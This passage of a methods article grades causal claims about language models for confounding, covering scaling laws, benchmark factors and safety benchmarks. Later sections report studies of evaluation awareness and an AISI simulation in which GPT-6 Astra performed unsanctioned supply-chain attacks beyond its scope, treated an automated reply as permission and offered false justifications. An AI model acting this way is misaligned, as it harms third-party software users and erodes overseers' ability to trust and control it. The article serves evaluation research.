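The third application was to chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Ruan and colleagues tested each model on maths problems with and without this prompt, so each model served as its own control and its gain is an effect of the prompt. They then predicted how large the gain would be in stronger models. But the curve relating the gain to capability compares different models, so it can still be confounded.

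### Why accurate predictions are not enough

Predicting a model's performance on a new task from its benchmark scores doesn't require knowing how it was trained, so the method works for GPT-4, whose training compute is secret. But developers can change those scores only indirectly, through their choices of data, size and training methods, and two choices that raise the scores equally may have very different effects on the new task.

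Ruan and colleagues found that the programming benchmark had a large weight in predicting agent performance, and they describe programming ability as driving that performance. This may be true, but the weight could be just as large if programming ability had no effect on agent performance. Suppose developers who add a lot of code to their training data always add practice with tools as well. The code raises a model's programming score by 10 points, and the practice raises its agent score by 10 points. The programming score then predicts the agent score perfectly, but a developer who adds only the code will raise the programming score by 10 points and leave the agent score unchanged.

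Testing on the held-out models can't reveal this error, because their developers had the same habits. Testing on later models is better, since habits may have changed, but four months leaves little time for that. Ruan and colleagues also acknowledge that their method doesn't account for contamination, or for differences within a family in how efficiently models turn compute into capability.

### What do the capability measures measure?

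Other researchers have found that a few dimensions summarise most benchmark scores. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, extracted three factors from the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, analysed 60 models and 44 benchmarks and also found a small number of shared dimensions. According to Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a single dimension approximates scores on 39 benchmarks well. The article calls what remains "Claudiness", after Anthropic's Claude models, which suggests that developers may leave a recognisable pattern in their models' scores.

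The dominant dimension in language models' scores may be little more than model size. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) argues that this is a problem both for principal components and for the factor models that psychologists use. Factor models allow for measurement error but leave out size, which strongly affects language models' scores. Ruan and colleagues' observational scaling law relates capability to scale but doesn't separate capability from measurement error. Kearns combines the two approaches in a statistical model in which size influences several capabilities, and these produce the scores with some error. The combined model predicted scores on held-out tasks better than the observational scaling law did, and it no longer had a dominant factor that stood in for size.

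This matters for the third adapted ROBINS-I question, whether researchers adjusted for an effect of the change under study. If the first component mostly reflects size, a study of size that adjusts for "general capability" comes close to adjusting for size. Kearns's model avoids the mislabelling, but anything else that differs between large and small models, such as their data, can still confound its estimate of the effect of size.

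Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, examined whether the relationship between size and score is the same everywhere. They analysed more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking to which many people submitted models, and let the gain from greater size vary with the benchmark, the architecture, the contributor and the type of post-training. They define the reliability of the average gain as

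*R* = *β*² / (*β*² + *V*),

where *β* is the average gain in score for a tenfold increase in parameters and *V* is the variance of the gain across these settings. For raw scores, *R* was 0.53. This implies that the gain has a standard deviation of about 0.94 times its average. If the gains follow a normal distribution, about one setting in seven would have larger models scoring *lower*. When Hardy and colleagues instead related size to a general factor estimated from the individual answers, reliability rose to 0.97.

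That is good evidence of a consistent pattern, but a consistent confounder could also produce it. If developers in every setting use cleaner data for their larger models, the estimated effect of size will be stable across settings but wrong, because it will include the effect of the cleaner data.

### Three attempts to get closer to causes

König and colleagues note that studies of existing models have made surprisingly little use of causal inference methods. An early exception is *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2022). They drew a causal diagram, used the backdoor criterion to choose what to adjust for, and estimated whether models complete a sentence such as "Barack Obama was born in" with whichever place appears most often alongside the name in the training data. They found this effect in the 32 models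 they studied. Their comparison is between facts, though, so it can't show why one model differs from another.

Three recent studies compare whole models. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (Cai, Cui et al., 2025) gives each model family its own term in the equation. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (Liu, Bertsch et al., 2025) relates scores to the design choices developers have documented. *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Jin, Syrgkanis et al., 2025) compares models that other people have fine-tuned from the same base model.

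| | Cai and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Jin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Hundreds of models, 12 benchmarks | 92 base models, 12 benchmarks | Over 1,500 fine-tuned models, 6 benchmarks |
| Relationship studied | From size and training tokens to scores | From design choices to scores | From one capability to another |
| What the analysis accounts for | Features that a whole family shares | Documented architecture and data | The base model |
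| What a causal reading requires | Families' hidden advantages are unrelated to size and tokens | The record includes every important choice | Separate influences on each capability are nearly independent |

### Giving each family its own term

In an invented example of what a family term can do, family P comes from a small developer and family Q from a richer one that filters its data more thoroughly.

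| Model | Training compute (operations) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| P-small | 10²² | 40 |
| P-large | 10²³ | 41 |
| Q-small | 10²³ | 49 |
| Q-large | 10²⁴ | 50 |

A straight line through all four data points rises by 5 points for each tenfold increase in compute. Within each family, the same increase adds only 1 point. The rest of the apparent gain arises because family Q has both more compute and cleaner data. Giving each family its own starting level removes this difference, even if nobody outside the two companies knows how they filtered their data.

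Ruan and colleagues give each family its own starting level and its own slope. Cai and colleagues object that this produces too many coefficients and predicts poorly. In their model, the skills of model *i* in family *l* are

*skills* = *α*_l + *βx*,

where *x* contains the model's size and number of training tokens and *α*_l represents what its family has in common. All families share *β*. A second set of equations links the skills to each benchmark and allows for guessing, so that a model with no relevant skill still scores about 25% on questions with four options.

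Sharing *β* across families makes better use of families with only two or three models, but it hides any real differences in how much each family gains from size.

Cai and colleagues also assume that each family term *α*_l is a random draw from a bell curve centred on zero, and that this curve is the same for every family, whatever its models' size and training tokens. Families P and Q violate this assumption because the family with the advantage also has more compute. In a simple linear model of this type, the estimate for the four models would fall between 1 and 5 points, and it would move towards 1 if each family had many models. Estimating a free starting level for every family avoids the assumption but leaves less data for estimating everything else.

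No family term can correct for factors that vary within a family. If Q's developer had filtered the data more carefully for Q-large than for Q-small, even a comparison between those two models would be confounded. A family term also absorbs the effect of any choice that the whole family shares, so this method can't estimate the effect of architecture if each developer uses the same architecture at every size.

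### Using documented design choices

Liu and colleagues collected information on 92 base models released between 2019 and 2024, with 11 million to 110 billion parameters. They recorded features such as the number of layers, the method of encoding word positions, and the proportions of web text, code, books and academic writing in the training data. They left out models with any post-training.

For each benchmark, Liu and colleagues trained one statistical model to predict scores from parameters and tokens alone, and another that could also use the other features. The extra features lowered the average prediction error on every benchmark, by about 3% on a set of maths questions and 28% on LAMBADA, the word-prediction test. Design choices therefore help predict scores even when size and tokens are known. The size of the improvement is less certain, because Liu and colleagues chose features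 by how much they reduced the error. With only 92 models, this can favour features that happen to suit the sample.

Models with more than about 20–25% code in their training data tended to do better at programming and worse on language tasks, so 15–25% seemed a reasonable compromise. Models that produced more web-like text tended to score lower on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions.

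These are associations. A developer who uses a lot of code is probably building a programming assistant and may make many other choices for that purpose. "More code" is also an incomplete description of a change, because a larger share of code means a smaller share of something else. Replacing advertisements with code could have a different effect from replacing textbooks with code.

Liu and colleagues then tested two of their findings with new training runs. They trained models with 460 million parameters on 10 billion tokens each, varying the share of code in one set and the share of web text in another. The results mostly agreed with the analysis of existing models, although a model trained on 50% web text did slightly better on one measure of truthfulness than a model trained on 30%. These runs provide causal evidence, but only for small models early in training. The study of existing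 models identified the two questions worth testing and suggested that the answers might also hold for larger models.

### Missing records and release dates

Many developers in the sample had not published their data mix. To estimate the missing mixes, Liu and colleagues generated 5,000 to 10,000 unprompted texts from each model and used another language model to classify them as web text, code and so on. A person who checked the classifier on 300 documents largely agreed with it (kappa 0.75). Where the true data mix was known, the share of web-like text in a model's output correlated closely with the share in its training data (*r* = 0.92).

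That correlation is strong, but researchers can check it only for models with published training data, and secretive developers may train their models differently. Like the loss on text from each domain, this stand-in could depend partly on model size, for example if larger models imitate rare kinds of text more faithfully. The features for writing style, such as sentence length, matched the training data less closely.

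Liu and colleagues included a model in their database only if they had at least its numbers of parameters and training tokens, which excluded models whose developers publish no details. If developers are more willing to document their successful models, the sample will overrepresent recipes that worked. Liu and colleagues tested for a related problem, in which noisy results look large and so attract attention. After they corrected for it, only small effects of the architectural choices remained. They note that they can't correct for designs that nobody released.

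Release date, one of the confounders listed earlier, is almost always public, so researchers can adjust for it even when other records are missing. But two developers may adopt the same data filter a year apart, and adjusting for date then leaves part of the filter's effect in the comparison. It can also be hard to separate the effect of a new architecture from that of release date if nearly all developers adopt it within a few months, because few models from the same year will differ in architecture.

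Release date remains a confounder despite the successful predictions by Ruan and colleagues. Their shared curve relates capability to performance on a new task, and it can stay the same for years while developers learn to get more capability from the same compute. A study of the effect of compute or architecture has to account for that improvement.

### Treating the base model as a common cause

Jin and colleagues study models that thousands of people have fine-tuned from base models such as Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 and submitted to the Open LLM Leaderboard. A strong base model tends to produce fine-tuned models that do well at everything. The base model is therefore a common cause of all their capabilities, and it creates correlations between those capabilities even if none of them affects another.

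The leaderboard lists a "base model" for each entry, but that model is often itself a fine-tuned version of another. Jin and colleagues traced the original base for 3,360 of 4,576 models and ran a separate principal component analysis for each of the eight most common bases. Five of these bases, all from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2 generations and with 7 to 14 billion parameters, had nearly the same three main components. The other three bases differed clearly from those five. One of the three was a much smaller Qwen 2.5 model, so bases from the same developer and generation did not always show the same pattern.

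These differences affect how well missing scores can be predicted. Jin and colleagues hid some scores of models based on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, and reconstructed them more accurately using only models with that base than using the whole leaderboard.

Jin and colleagues treat fine-tuning as an intervention on a few hidden capabilities. If capability 1 affects capability 2, fine-tuning that improves the first will also improve the second. Their analysis allows the strength of this effect to vary between base models, but requires the order of the capabilities and their relationship to the benchmarks to stay the same. For each base model, they use a statistical method to look for independent sources of variation in the scores. The source for the first capability should correspond to the same combination of benchmarks in every base model, because no earlier capability affects it. The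 combination for the second may also contain some of the first, in an amount that varies between base models. They can use this pattern to infer an order that the correlations for a single base model would not reveal.

The final model was fitted to fine-tuned versions of four base models, two from Llama and two from Qwen. It links three capabilities in a chain, from general problem-solving to following instructions to mathematical reasoning. This suggests that training a language model to follow instructions may also improve its mathematics.

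This conclusion requires the sources of variation to be nearly independent. They may well not be, because people may fine-tune models on datasets that contain both instructions and maths problems. Instruction-following and maths scores would then rise together even if neither ability helped the other. Jin and colleagues allow for some dependence and calculate how much remains, but they select the causal model that makes it small rather than observing how people chose their data.

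Measurement may also explain part of the maths result. Jin and colleagues note that maths problems often require answers in a precise format, so a model that learns to follow instructions may score higher without reasoning any better. Someone could test both explanations by fine-tuning one base model on instructions with no mathematical content, then scoring its maths answers with and without the format requirement.

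Comparing models fine-tuned from the same base removes all differences in pretraining, much like the earlier comparisons of models before and after post-training. It doesn't remove differences between the people who did the fine-tuning, and it can't show how to pretrain a better base.

### Thousands of models, few independent ones

Many leaderboard entries are versions of the same few base models, made by fine-tuning them, merging the parameters of several models, or storing the parameters with less precision. Hardy and colleagues call this problem *pseudo-replication*. An analysis that treats these entries as independent will underestimate the uncertainty in its results and give popular model families too much weight.

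Suppose 4,000 entries come from 20 base models, with 200 entries each, and the scores of two entries with the same base have a correlation of 0.8. For estimating an average score, the equivalent number of independent models is

4,000 / (1 + 199 × 0.8) ≈ 25.

For a claim about pretraining, the useful sample size is roughly the number of separately pretrained models. Adding another 4,000 fine-tuned versions of the same 20 base models would hardly change it. For a claim about fine-tuning, those versions do add information, because researchers can compare different fine-tuning methods on the same base model.

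Related models can also make a prediction test too easy. If the 70-billion-parameter model from a family is in the training data and the 13-billion-parameter model is in the test data, a statistical program may do well by recognising the family. Holding out whole families tests more strictly whether a relationship applies to a new developer's training recipe.

Hardy and colleagues found that who submitted a model accounted for about 9% of the variance in scores, more than architecture or type of post-training. Differences associated with model size accounted for about 40%. They warn against reading the 9% as the effect of a contributor's skill, since it also reflects how well contributors documented their models and other undisclosed differences in training.

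### How large could the bias be?

The bias calculation used earlier to compare two drugs also works for a gradual change, such as an increase in compute. Let *y* be a model's score, *x* the base-10 logarithm of its compute and *u* a factor that the analysis leaves out. Suppose the score follows

*y* = *a* + *τx* + *γu* + *e*.

Here *τ* is the true effect of a tenfold increase in compute, *γ* is the effect of one unit of the omitted factor, and *e* is random variation unrelated to the other two. The omitted factor also tends to rise with compute:

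*u* = *c* + *δx* + *v*,

where *v* is the part of *u* unrelated to compute. Replacing *u* in the first equation gives

*y* = (*a* + *γc*) + (*τ* + *γδ*)*x* + (*γv* + *e*).

A regression of score on compute alone estimates *τ* + *γδ* instead of the true effect of compute, *τ*. Here *γ* is the effect of the omitted factor on score, and *δ* is that factor's association with compute. If the analysis adjusts for other variables, *δ* is the association that remains after that adjustment.

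For the four models from families P and Q, the observed gain was 5 points per tenfold increase in compute. Suppose the omitted factor is how thoroughly the developer filtered its data, rated from 0 to 1. Family P rates 0 and family Q rates 0.4. Moving from 0 to 1 adds 20 points to a model's benchmark score. Across the four models, the filtering rating rises by 0.2 per tenfold increase in compute. The bias is then 20 × 0.2 = 4 points, and the true gain is 5 − 4 = 1 point.

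Outsiders would not know either number, but they can try a range of values. The table shows the true gain implied by an observed gain of 5 points.

| Effect of one unit of filtering | Filtering rises by 0.1 per tenfold compute | By 0.2 | By 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 20 points | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| 30 points | 2 | −1 | −4 |

In this sensitivity analysis, the true gain from compute is zero if filtering's effect per unit, multiplied by its increase in units, equals 5 points. This would happen, for example, if filtering added 20 points per unit and increased by 0.25 units. Someone who claims that compute raises scores would have to argue that the real product is smaller than 5.

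Other kinds of study can narrow the range. An ablation on small models could estimate the effect of filtering, and model families with published training recipes could show how closely filtering follows compute. If these sources put the effect between 15 and 25 points and the association between filtering and compute between 0.1 and 0.3, the bias is between 1.5 and 7.5 points. The true gain would then be between −2.5 and 3.5 points, so the data would not show whether more compute helps.

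The formula has limits. When several factors are omitted, their biases add up and may partly cancel, so correcting only one bias can make an estimate worse. The equations also assume straight-line relationships, which is a poor approximation when scores are close to chance or to 100%.

The same arithmetic applies to a real estimate. Liu and colleagues report that models with grouped-query attention, a design that saves memory when a model generates text, scored about 3.4 percentage points higher after adjustment for parameters and tokens. The design spread during the years their sample covers. In the earlier 56-model study, models released after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher on MMLU than older ones at equal compute. Suppose 60% of the models with grouped-query attention were that new, compared with 10% of the others. On a benchmark like MMLU, the difference in dates alone would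 produce a gap of 7 × (0.6 − 0.1) = 3.5 points. Adding release date to the regression would be a simple way to check for this, if the sample contains enough old models with the design and enough new ones without it.

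## How do claims about AI safety fare under these questions?

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether safety benchmarks measure anything besides general capability. They used principal component analysis, which Ruan and colleagues also applied to published models that year. They gave 26 chat models a capability score based on 12 benchmarks, then calculated the rank correlation between that score and the models' scores on each safety benchmark. A rank correlation of 1 means that two rankings are identical, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

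Scores on two benchmarks of how well a model's answers satisfy people closely follow capability. The correlation with capability was 0.79 for MT-Bench, in which a language model grades conversations, and 0.62 for Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous models. Ordinary capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 0.68 on average, so by that standard the two preference benchmarks look much like capability benchmarks. A developer could therefore present a model that is merely more capable as a safer one, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

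The finding is a sound but imprecise description of those models. With 26 models, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.62 runs from about 0.3 to 0.8.

Ren and colleagues also suggest that more parameters and training data can raise safety scores on their own, which is a causal claim. Developers with the most compute may also do the most preference training, which would produce the same correlation, as safety training did for the eight invented models. But the correlation between capability and MT-Bench was still 0.64 among base models, which have had no preference training, and this counts against that explanation. Cleaner pretraining data in the larger models could still be responsible, so "serious risk of bias" is a fair judgement of the causal claim.

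The study's correlations with training compute were almost the same as those with capability (0.80 for MT-Bench and 0.62 for Chatbot Arena). Kearns's later objection that a first principal component may largely stand in for model size weakens the case for treating the two sets of correlations as separate evidence. If capability and compute both track size, they are nearly the same result.

### Does evaluation awareness rise with size?

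A model that can recognise a test might behave better in it than in ordinary use. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, claim that it rises with model size along a smooth curve and that model capacity is a key driver.

They measured awareness with probes, which detect information in a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They averaged the activations for prompts about testing, did the same for prompts about ordinary use, and used the difference between the two averages as a direction. They checked how well this direction separated 400 other texts, half of them from tests. The score, AUROC, is the probability that the probe ranks a random text of one kind above a random text of the other, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For each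 model, they kept the score from the best layer.

The main analysis covers four families, which differ in far more than size. Chaudhary and colleagues report 15 models in total but name only ten in these families: five from Gemma 3, two each from Llama 3.1 and Phi-3, and one from GPT-OSS. Only Gemma 3 has enough sizes to show a curve, and its largest model departs from the trend. They also tested Qwen 2.5, where awareness did not rise with size, but left it out of the main analysis, citing reports of contaminated benchmarks. Excluding this family, which contradicts the hypothesis, makes the trend look more regular.

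*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) tested more model sizes per family with nearly the same probes. It also asked each model directly whether a text came from a test.

| Family | Parameters (billions) | Best AUROC, in order of size | Correct when asked, in order of size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7, 14, 32 | 0.71, 0.79, 0.79, 0.69, 0.75, 0.73 | 56%, 49%, 48%, 59%, 62%, 59% |
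| Gemma 2 | 2, 9, 27 | 0.76, 0.66, 0.59 | 77%, 61%, 51% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1, 3 | 0.87, 0.69 | 51%, 52% |

The trend does not hold within these families. With 200 texts of each kind, an AUROC near 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.024, so some of the variation among the Qwen models could be chance. The fall in Gemma 2 is much too large to be chance. Manek looked for signs that the models had memorised the test texts and found none, which weakens the reason for excluding Qwen.

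Both studies used models as released, so even models in the same family may have had different post-training at different sizes. Neither study ran the firmer test of giving base models of several sizes identical post-training and then measuring their awareness.

The probes may not be measuring awareness either. The best layer for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model was at a relative depth of 0.021, which corresponds to the first of 48 layers. Manek recorded the activations before that layer's attention step, where a model first combines information from different tokens, so a score there can only reflect which tokens a text contains. The AUROC of 0.75 therefore shows that the test texts and the ordinary texts use different words, not that the model recognises a test. Keeping the best layer also favours larger models, because they usually have more layers and so more chances of a high score.

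The claim that size increases evaluation awareness has a critical risk of bias. Chaudhary and colleagues restricted their sample to instruction-tuned models, but didn't control for the data, the developer or the content of the post-training. They also propose using their curve to forecast the behaviour of larger models, but a forecast has to fit new models, and the model families in Manek's study don't follow the curve.

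Which of two models ranks as more aware of being tested can depend on how researchers define awareness. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude models worked as simulated research assistants. Without a separate reasoning step, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 26.5% of cases, compared with 12.7% for a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5. But when the researchers asked the models to tell tests from real use, the Opus model was 2–3% more accurate in some settings.

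### A simulated attack by GPT-6 Astra

In the summer of 2026, AI agents assigned cybersecurity exercises attacked real open-source projects. One such incident happened during AISI's own testing. AISI then built a simulation to measure how often OpenAI's models would do the same, and released the results on 28 September 2026, according to its list of publications.

Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, compared GPT-6 Astra with two older models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. A supply-chain attack puts malicious code into software that the real target uses. Each scenario gave the model a machine to break into and a list of networks that were in scope. Most scenarios began with a summary of the model's supposed earlier attempts, all of which had failed. Internet access appeared to be on by accident. Another language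 model, usually Claude Opus 5, simulated the whole environment by making up the result of each command.

The researchers ran each of 100 scenarios five times, with a limit of 200 turns. They switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, filters meant to block this kind of activity, so the results describe the model rather than the product. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs and Sol in 6.3%. GPT-5.5 never did, but Souly and colleagues tested it on fewer scenarios.

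The 22.9-point gap between Astra and Sol is too large to be sampling error. In the worst case, the five runs of a scenario would always end the same way, and the 500 runs would give only as much information as 100 independent runs. Even then, the gap would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 13 to 33 points.

The choice of scenarios also makes little difference. Ten of the 100 scenarios were those in which Astra had misbehaved most in early testing, and Astra completed an attack in 26 of 50 runs on them. If the 29.2% covers all 100 scenarios, it represents 146 attacks in 500 runs. Without those ten scenarios, the rate would be 120 in 450 runs, or 26.7%.

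The comparison therefore supports the claim that Astra completes far more unsanctioned attacks than Sol in this simulation with the classifiers off. This claim is descriptive, so there is no confounding to remove.

### Blaming one change in the training

Souly and colleagues make no claim about which part of Astra's training is responsible, but their readers may well want to. OpenAI writes in its system card for Astra that its alignment improvements ranged from what went into the pretraining data to how the model's work was graded during reinforcement learning. A reader might conclude, for example, that the new grading made the model more prone to attack.

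The target experiment for this claim would use several training runs with Astra's full recipe, half randomly assigned to the new grading and half to the grading used for Sol. The outcome would be the share of simulated runs in which the finished model completes an attack. Every model would have the same scenarios, turn limit and reasoning effort.

AISI had one finished model of each kind. The table uses the same terms as the one for the deception claim. "Not reported" refers to AISI's comparison, and the directions of bias are again hypotheses.

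| Factor | Difference between Sol and Astra | Controlled? | Possible bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | None | Yes | None |
| Parameters, tokens and compute | Not reported | No | Upward if Astra is larger and larger models complete more attacks |
| Pretraining data | Changed | No | Downward if the new data improved alignment, as OpenAI intended |
| Tasks in reinforcement learning | Not reported | No | Upward if Astra had more practice at long cyber tasks |
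| Exposure to the test task | Not reported | No | Downward if Astra trained on similar tests of staying in scope |
| Architecture and tuning | Not reported | No | Unpredictable |
| Descent or distillation | Not reported | No | Unpredictable |
| Release date | Astra is newer | No | Unpredictable |

The answer to question 1.1 is "strong no", because OpenAI itself names a second change that could affect the outcome, so questions 1.2 and 1.3 don't apply. The answer to question 1.4 is "probably yes", because Astra is also much better at hacking than Sol. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success on the easy challenges rose from 14% with Sol to 63% with Astra in tests on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a simulated company network that Astra took over in every completed run and Sol in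 none. New grading might explain some of that improvement, but probably not all.

The claim about grading is therefore at critical risk of bias. An assessor could have reached this judgment from the screening questions alone, because nobody adjusted the result for anything and the potential for confounding is obvious.

### Willing or merely able?

The difference in skill also makes it hard to tell how much of the gap in attack rates reflects willingness to attack. To finish an attack, a model had to create a false identity, and many runs ended at that step because the model couldn't solve a simulated CAPTCHA or obtain a disposable email address. Suppose both models tried to attack in 40% of runs, and Astra succeeded in 73% of its attempts and Sol in 16%. They would then complete attacks in about 29% and 6% of runs, almost exactly the observed rates, even though they were equally willing to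 attack.

Counting how often each model *begins* an attack would be better evidence of willingness. Souly and colleagues break the attacks into stages, from researching an outside project to delivering the code, and describe Astra as taking unsanctioned actions at a higher rate. But even the early stages take some skill, because a model has to think of the attack before it can look for a project to corrupt. The turn limit adds to the difficulty because a slower model may run out of turns, and AISI reports elsewhere that raising such limits changes how capable a model appears.

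Whether to remove the effect of skill depends on the question. Someone deciding how securely to contain Astra should leave it in, because a model that can finish an attack is more dangerous than one that can't. Someone studying Astra's willingness to break rules would want to remove it, but matching the models on hacking scores could over-adjust in the way described earlier.

### Differences that arose during the test

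Astra remarked more often than Sol that its environment seemed simulated, and it sometimes gave this as a reason for attacking. Recognising the simulation may therefore have made Astra behave worse, whereas the usual concern is that models behave better when they recognise a test. If so, Astra would attack real targets less often than it attacked simulated ones. This awareness could explain the whole gap between the models only if about 78% of Astra's attacks disappeared in a real setting while all of Sol's remained (Sol's 6.3 is 22% of Astra's 29.2).

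Souly and colleagues don't think Astra's explanations are enough to establish why it attacked. Astra once wrote that a string was fake because it had 63 characters instead of 64, but the string had 64. The remark about the simulation may therefore have been an excuse for the attack rather than its cause.

The language model running the simulation also occasionally went back and tried again, for example after Astra had spotted a mistake, and each retry created a new branch. If the researchers counted an attack in any branch, a model that noticed more mistakes would have had more chances to attack. The earlier AISI case study kept separate counts for the last branch, for any branch and for the average over branches. Comparing such counts would show whether this matters.

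The models also differed in whether they asked for permission. In the ten scenarios where Astra had misbehaved most, it asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs, while Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. Each time, Astra received an automated message telling it to go on and use its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated this as approval. A human operator might have refused, so Astra's attack rate could be lower under supervision. Repeating the test with a reply that refuses permission would show by how much.

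All these differences concern how the outcome is measured, not confounding. They matter most for predictions about real use. Souly and colleagues accept that simulation awareness may explain part of the increase between models.

### The whole recipe, and one sentence

A broader causal claim would be that OpenAI's entire move from Sol's recipe to Astra's raised the attack rate. The treatment would then be the whole set of changes, including larger size, different data and new grading, so none of these could be confounders. This is the rare case in which version 2 of ROBINS-I allows a plain "low" rating for confounding.

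The bundle claim doesn't show which change mattered, and it is based on one training run per recipe. AISI's 500 test runs all used the same finished model, so they can't show how much the attack rate would vary between training runs.

Souly and colleagues also ran an experiment on Astra alone. The instructions for one published scenario list two networks as in scope, and another network and the scoring machine as out of scope, but don't mention the internet. The researchers added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope" and repeated the ten scenarios in which Astra had misbehaved most. Completed attacks fell from 26 in 50 runs to 4 in 49.

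The units here are test runs, not training runs. In the target experiment, researchers would randomly assign each run to include the extra sentence or not. The actual experiment comes close to this because both sets of runs use the same model, so every factor in the confounder table is the same. The simulation could still differ if the researchers changed it between the two sets of runs, or if the language model running it reacted to the new sentence. Neither is likely to account for a fall of 44 points.

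Scenarios chosen for extreme results tend to give milder ones when repeated. If the 26 attacks came from the early tests that the researchers used to choose the scenarios, this drop would look like an effect of the sentence. However, the researchers improved the simulation after early testing and present results from the improved version, so the baseline probably comes from later runs.

| | The new grading increased attacks | The whole change of recipe increased attacks | The extra sentence reduced Astra's attacks |
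|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Control of important confounders | Strong no | Yes | Probably yes |
| 1.2 Good measurement of them | Not applicable | Yes | Yes |
| 1.3 Adjustment for effects of the change | Not applicable | No | No |
| 1.4 Signs of serious uncontrolled confounding | Probably yes | No | No |
| Risk of bias due to confounding | Critical | Low | Low (except for concerns about uncontrolled confounding) |

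For the whole recipe, there was nothing to control or measure, so the answers to questions 1.1 and 1.2 are "yes" under the tool's guidance.

The experiment with the extra sentence suggests that many of Astra's attacks depended on a gap in the instructions. Help Net Security reported in its headline that Astra attacked "despite being told not to", which fits the 4 attacks in 49 runs much better than the 29.2%. Those 4 are still worrying, because a clear instruction should have prevented all of them.

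The result does not show why Astra attacks more than Sol, because the researchers report results with the extra sentence only for Astra. Testing Sol with and without the sentence would help. If both models attacked in only a few percent of runs when the sentence was included, the original gap would mainly reflect how each model handles unclear instructions.

### OpenAI's opposite result

OpenAI's own tests suggest the opposite. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. OpenAI concludes that Astra is better aligned and better at staying within its authorised scope. In tests of web browsing and office work, OpenAI also found Astra less likely than Sol to take harmful actions such as unauthorised transactions.

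Both sets of results can be correct. Most coding tasks have a legitimate solution, while in AISI's scenarios every legitimate approach seemed to have failed. A model could easily behave better than its predecessor in the first situation and worse in the second. Whether it is "better aligned" would then depend on the outcome measured, so a claim that it is should name that outcome.

If OpenAI credits the lower number of flags to its alignment work, that claim has the same weakness as blaming the new grading for the attacks. Astra is more capable, and a more capable coding model may cause fewer accidents, such as deleting the wrong file, without any change in how well it follows rules. Ren and colleagues described this problem in 2024. To support the claim, OpenAI would need to compare versions of Astra with and without the alignment changes.

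### Should a confounded warning count?

Many people in AI safety will object to grading this strict. Since nobody can afford to randomise dozens of frontier runs, almost every causal claim about the training of frontier models will be at serious or critical risk of bias. Readers may ignore a warning because its evidence is rated at "critical" risk, and the harm may occur before better evidence is available.

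Many precautions don't depend on knowing the cause. Souly and colleagues recommend monitoring an agent and sandboxing it, which means isolating it from outside systems. Both make sense if Astra sometimes attacks outsiders, whatever part of its training is responsible. Suppose containment costs $10,000, an attack on a widely used project would cost $10 million, and there is a 1% chance that containment prevents one. The expected saving is $100,000, ten times the cost of containment, although the attack will probably never happen.

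The UK's National Cyber Security Centre took a similar view of Astra's success on the simulated company network. According to Help Net Security, its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, said the test did not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. He still advised organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

But none of this requires a better grade for the causal claim. The grade of "critical" applies to the claim that the new grading increased attacks. It does not affect the observation that Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, which is what justifies the sandbox.

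Confusing the two can do harm when someone acts on the supposed cause. Suppose Astra's greater skill added 30 points to the attack rate and the new grading removed 7, so the rate rose from 6% for Sol to 29% for Astra. A developer who blamed the new grading for the rise and restored the old grading would raise the rate to 36%.

Claims about frontier models are likely to get poor grades because developers can't randomise frontier runs, but that is no reason to inflate the grades. The same is true of studies of smoking. Claims about the same frontier model can still get different grades. AISI's tests of Astra, for example, support one claim at critical risk and two at low risk. Developers can also randomise or match parts of the process that cost far less than a full run, such as a late stage of post-training. The matched pretraining studies did this with whole runs at a smaller scale.

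Reassuring claims have to be graded by the same standard as warnings, even if people should act on the grades differently. A company that relaxes its monitoring because it believes its new alignment method works is relying on a causal claim. It is reasonable to demand stronger evidence before removing a safeguard than before adding one, because a mistaken warning may lead to some unnecessary monitoring, while mistaken reassurance may let an attack through.

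### What developers would have to disclose

Most of the differences in the confounder table for Astra and Sol are listed as "not reported". A developer could fill them in by describing how the two models differ, without publishing either recipe in full.

| Question | What the developer would disclose |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | Whether the models share a pretrained base; the ratios of their parameters, tokens and compute; data sources added or removed; every stage of post-training; any training on another model's outputs |
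| 1.2 | Amounts rather than labels, such as the number of reinforcement-learning tasks of each kind, with samples of the old and new grading |
| 1.3 | The dates of tests on unfinished versions, and any changes made in response |
| 1.4 | Results from all internal ablations, including those that found no effect; variation between seeds; the number of candidate models tested before release |

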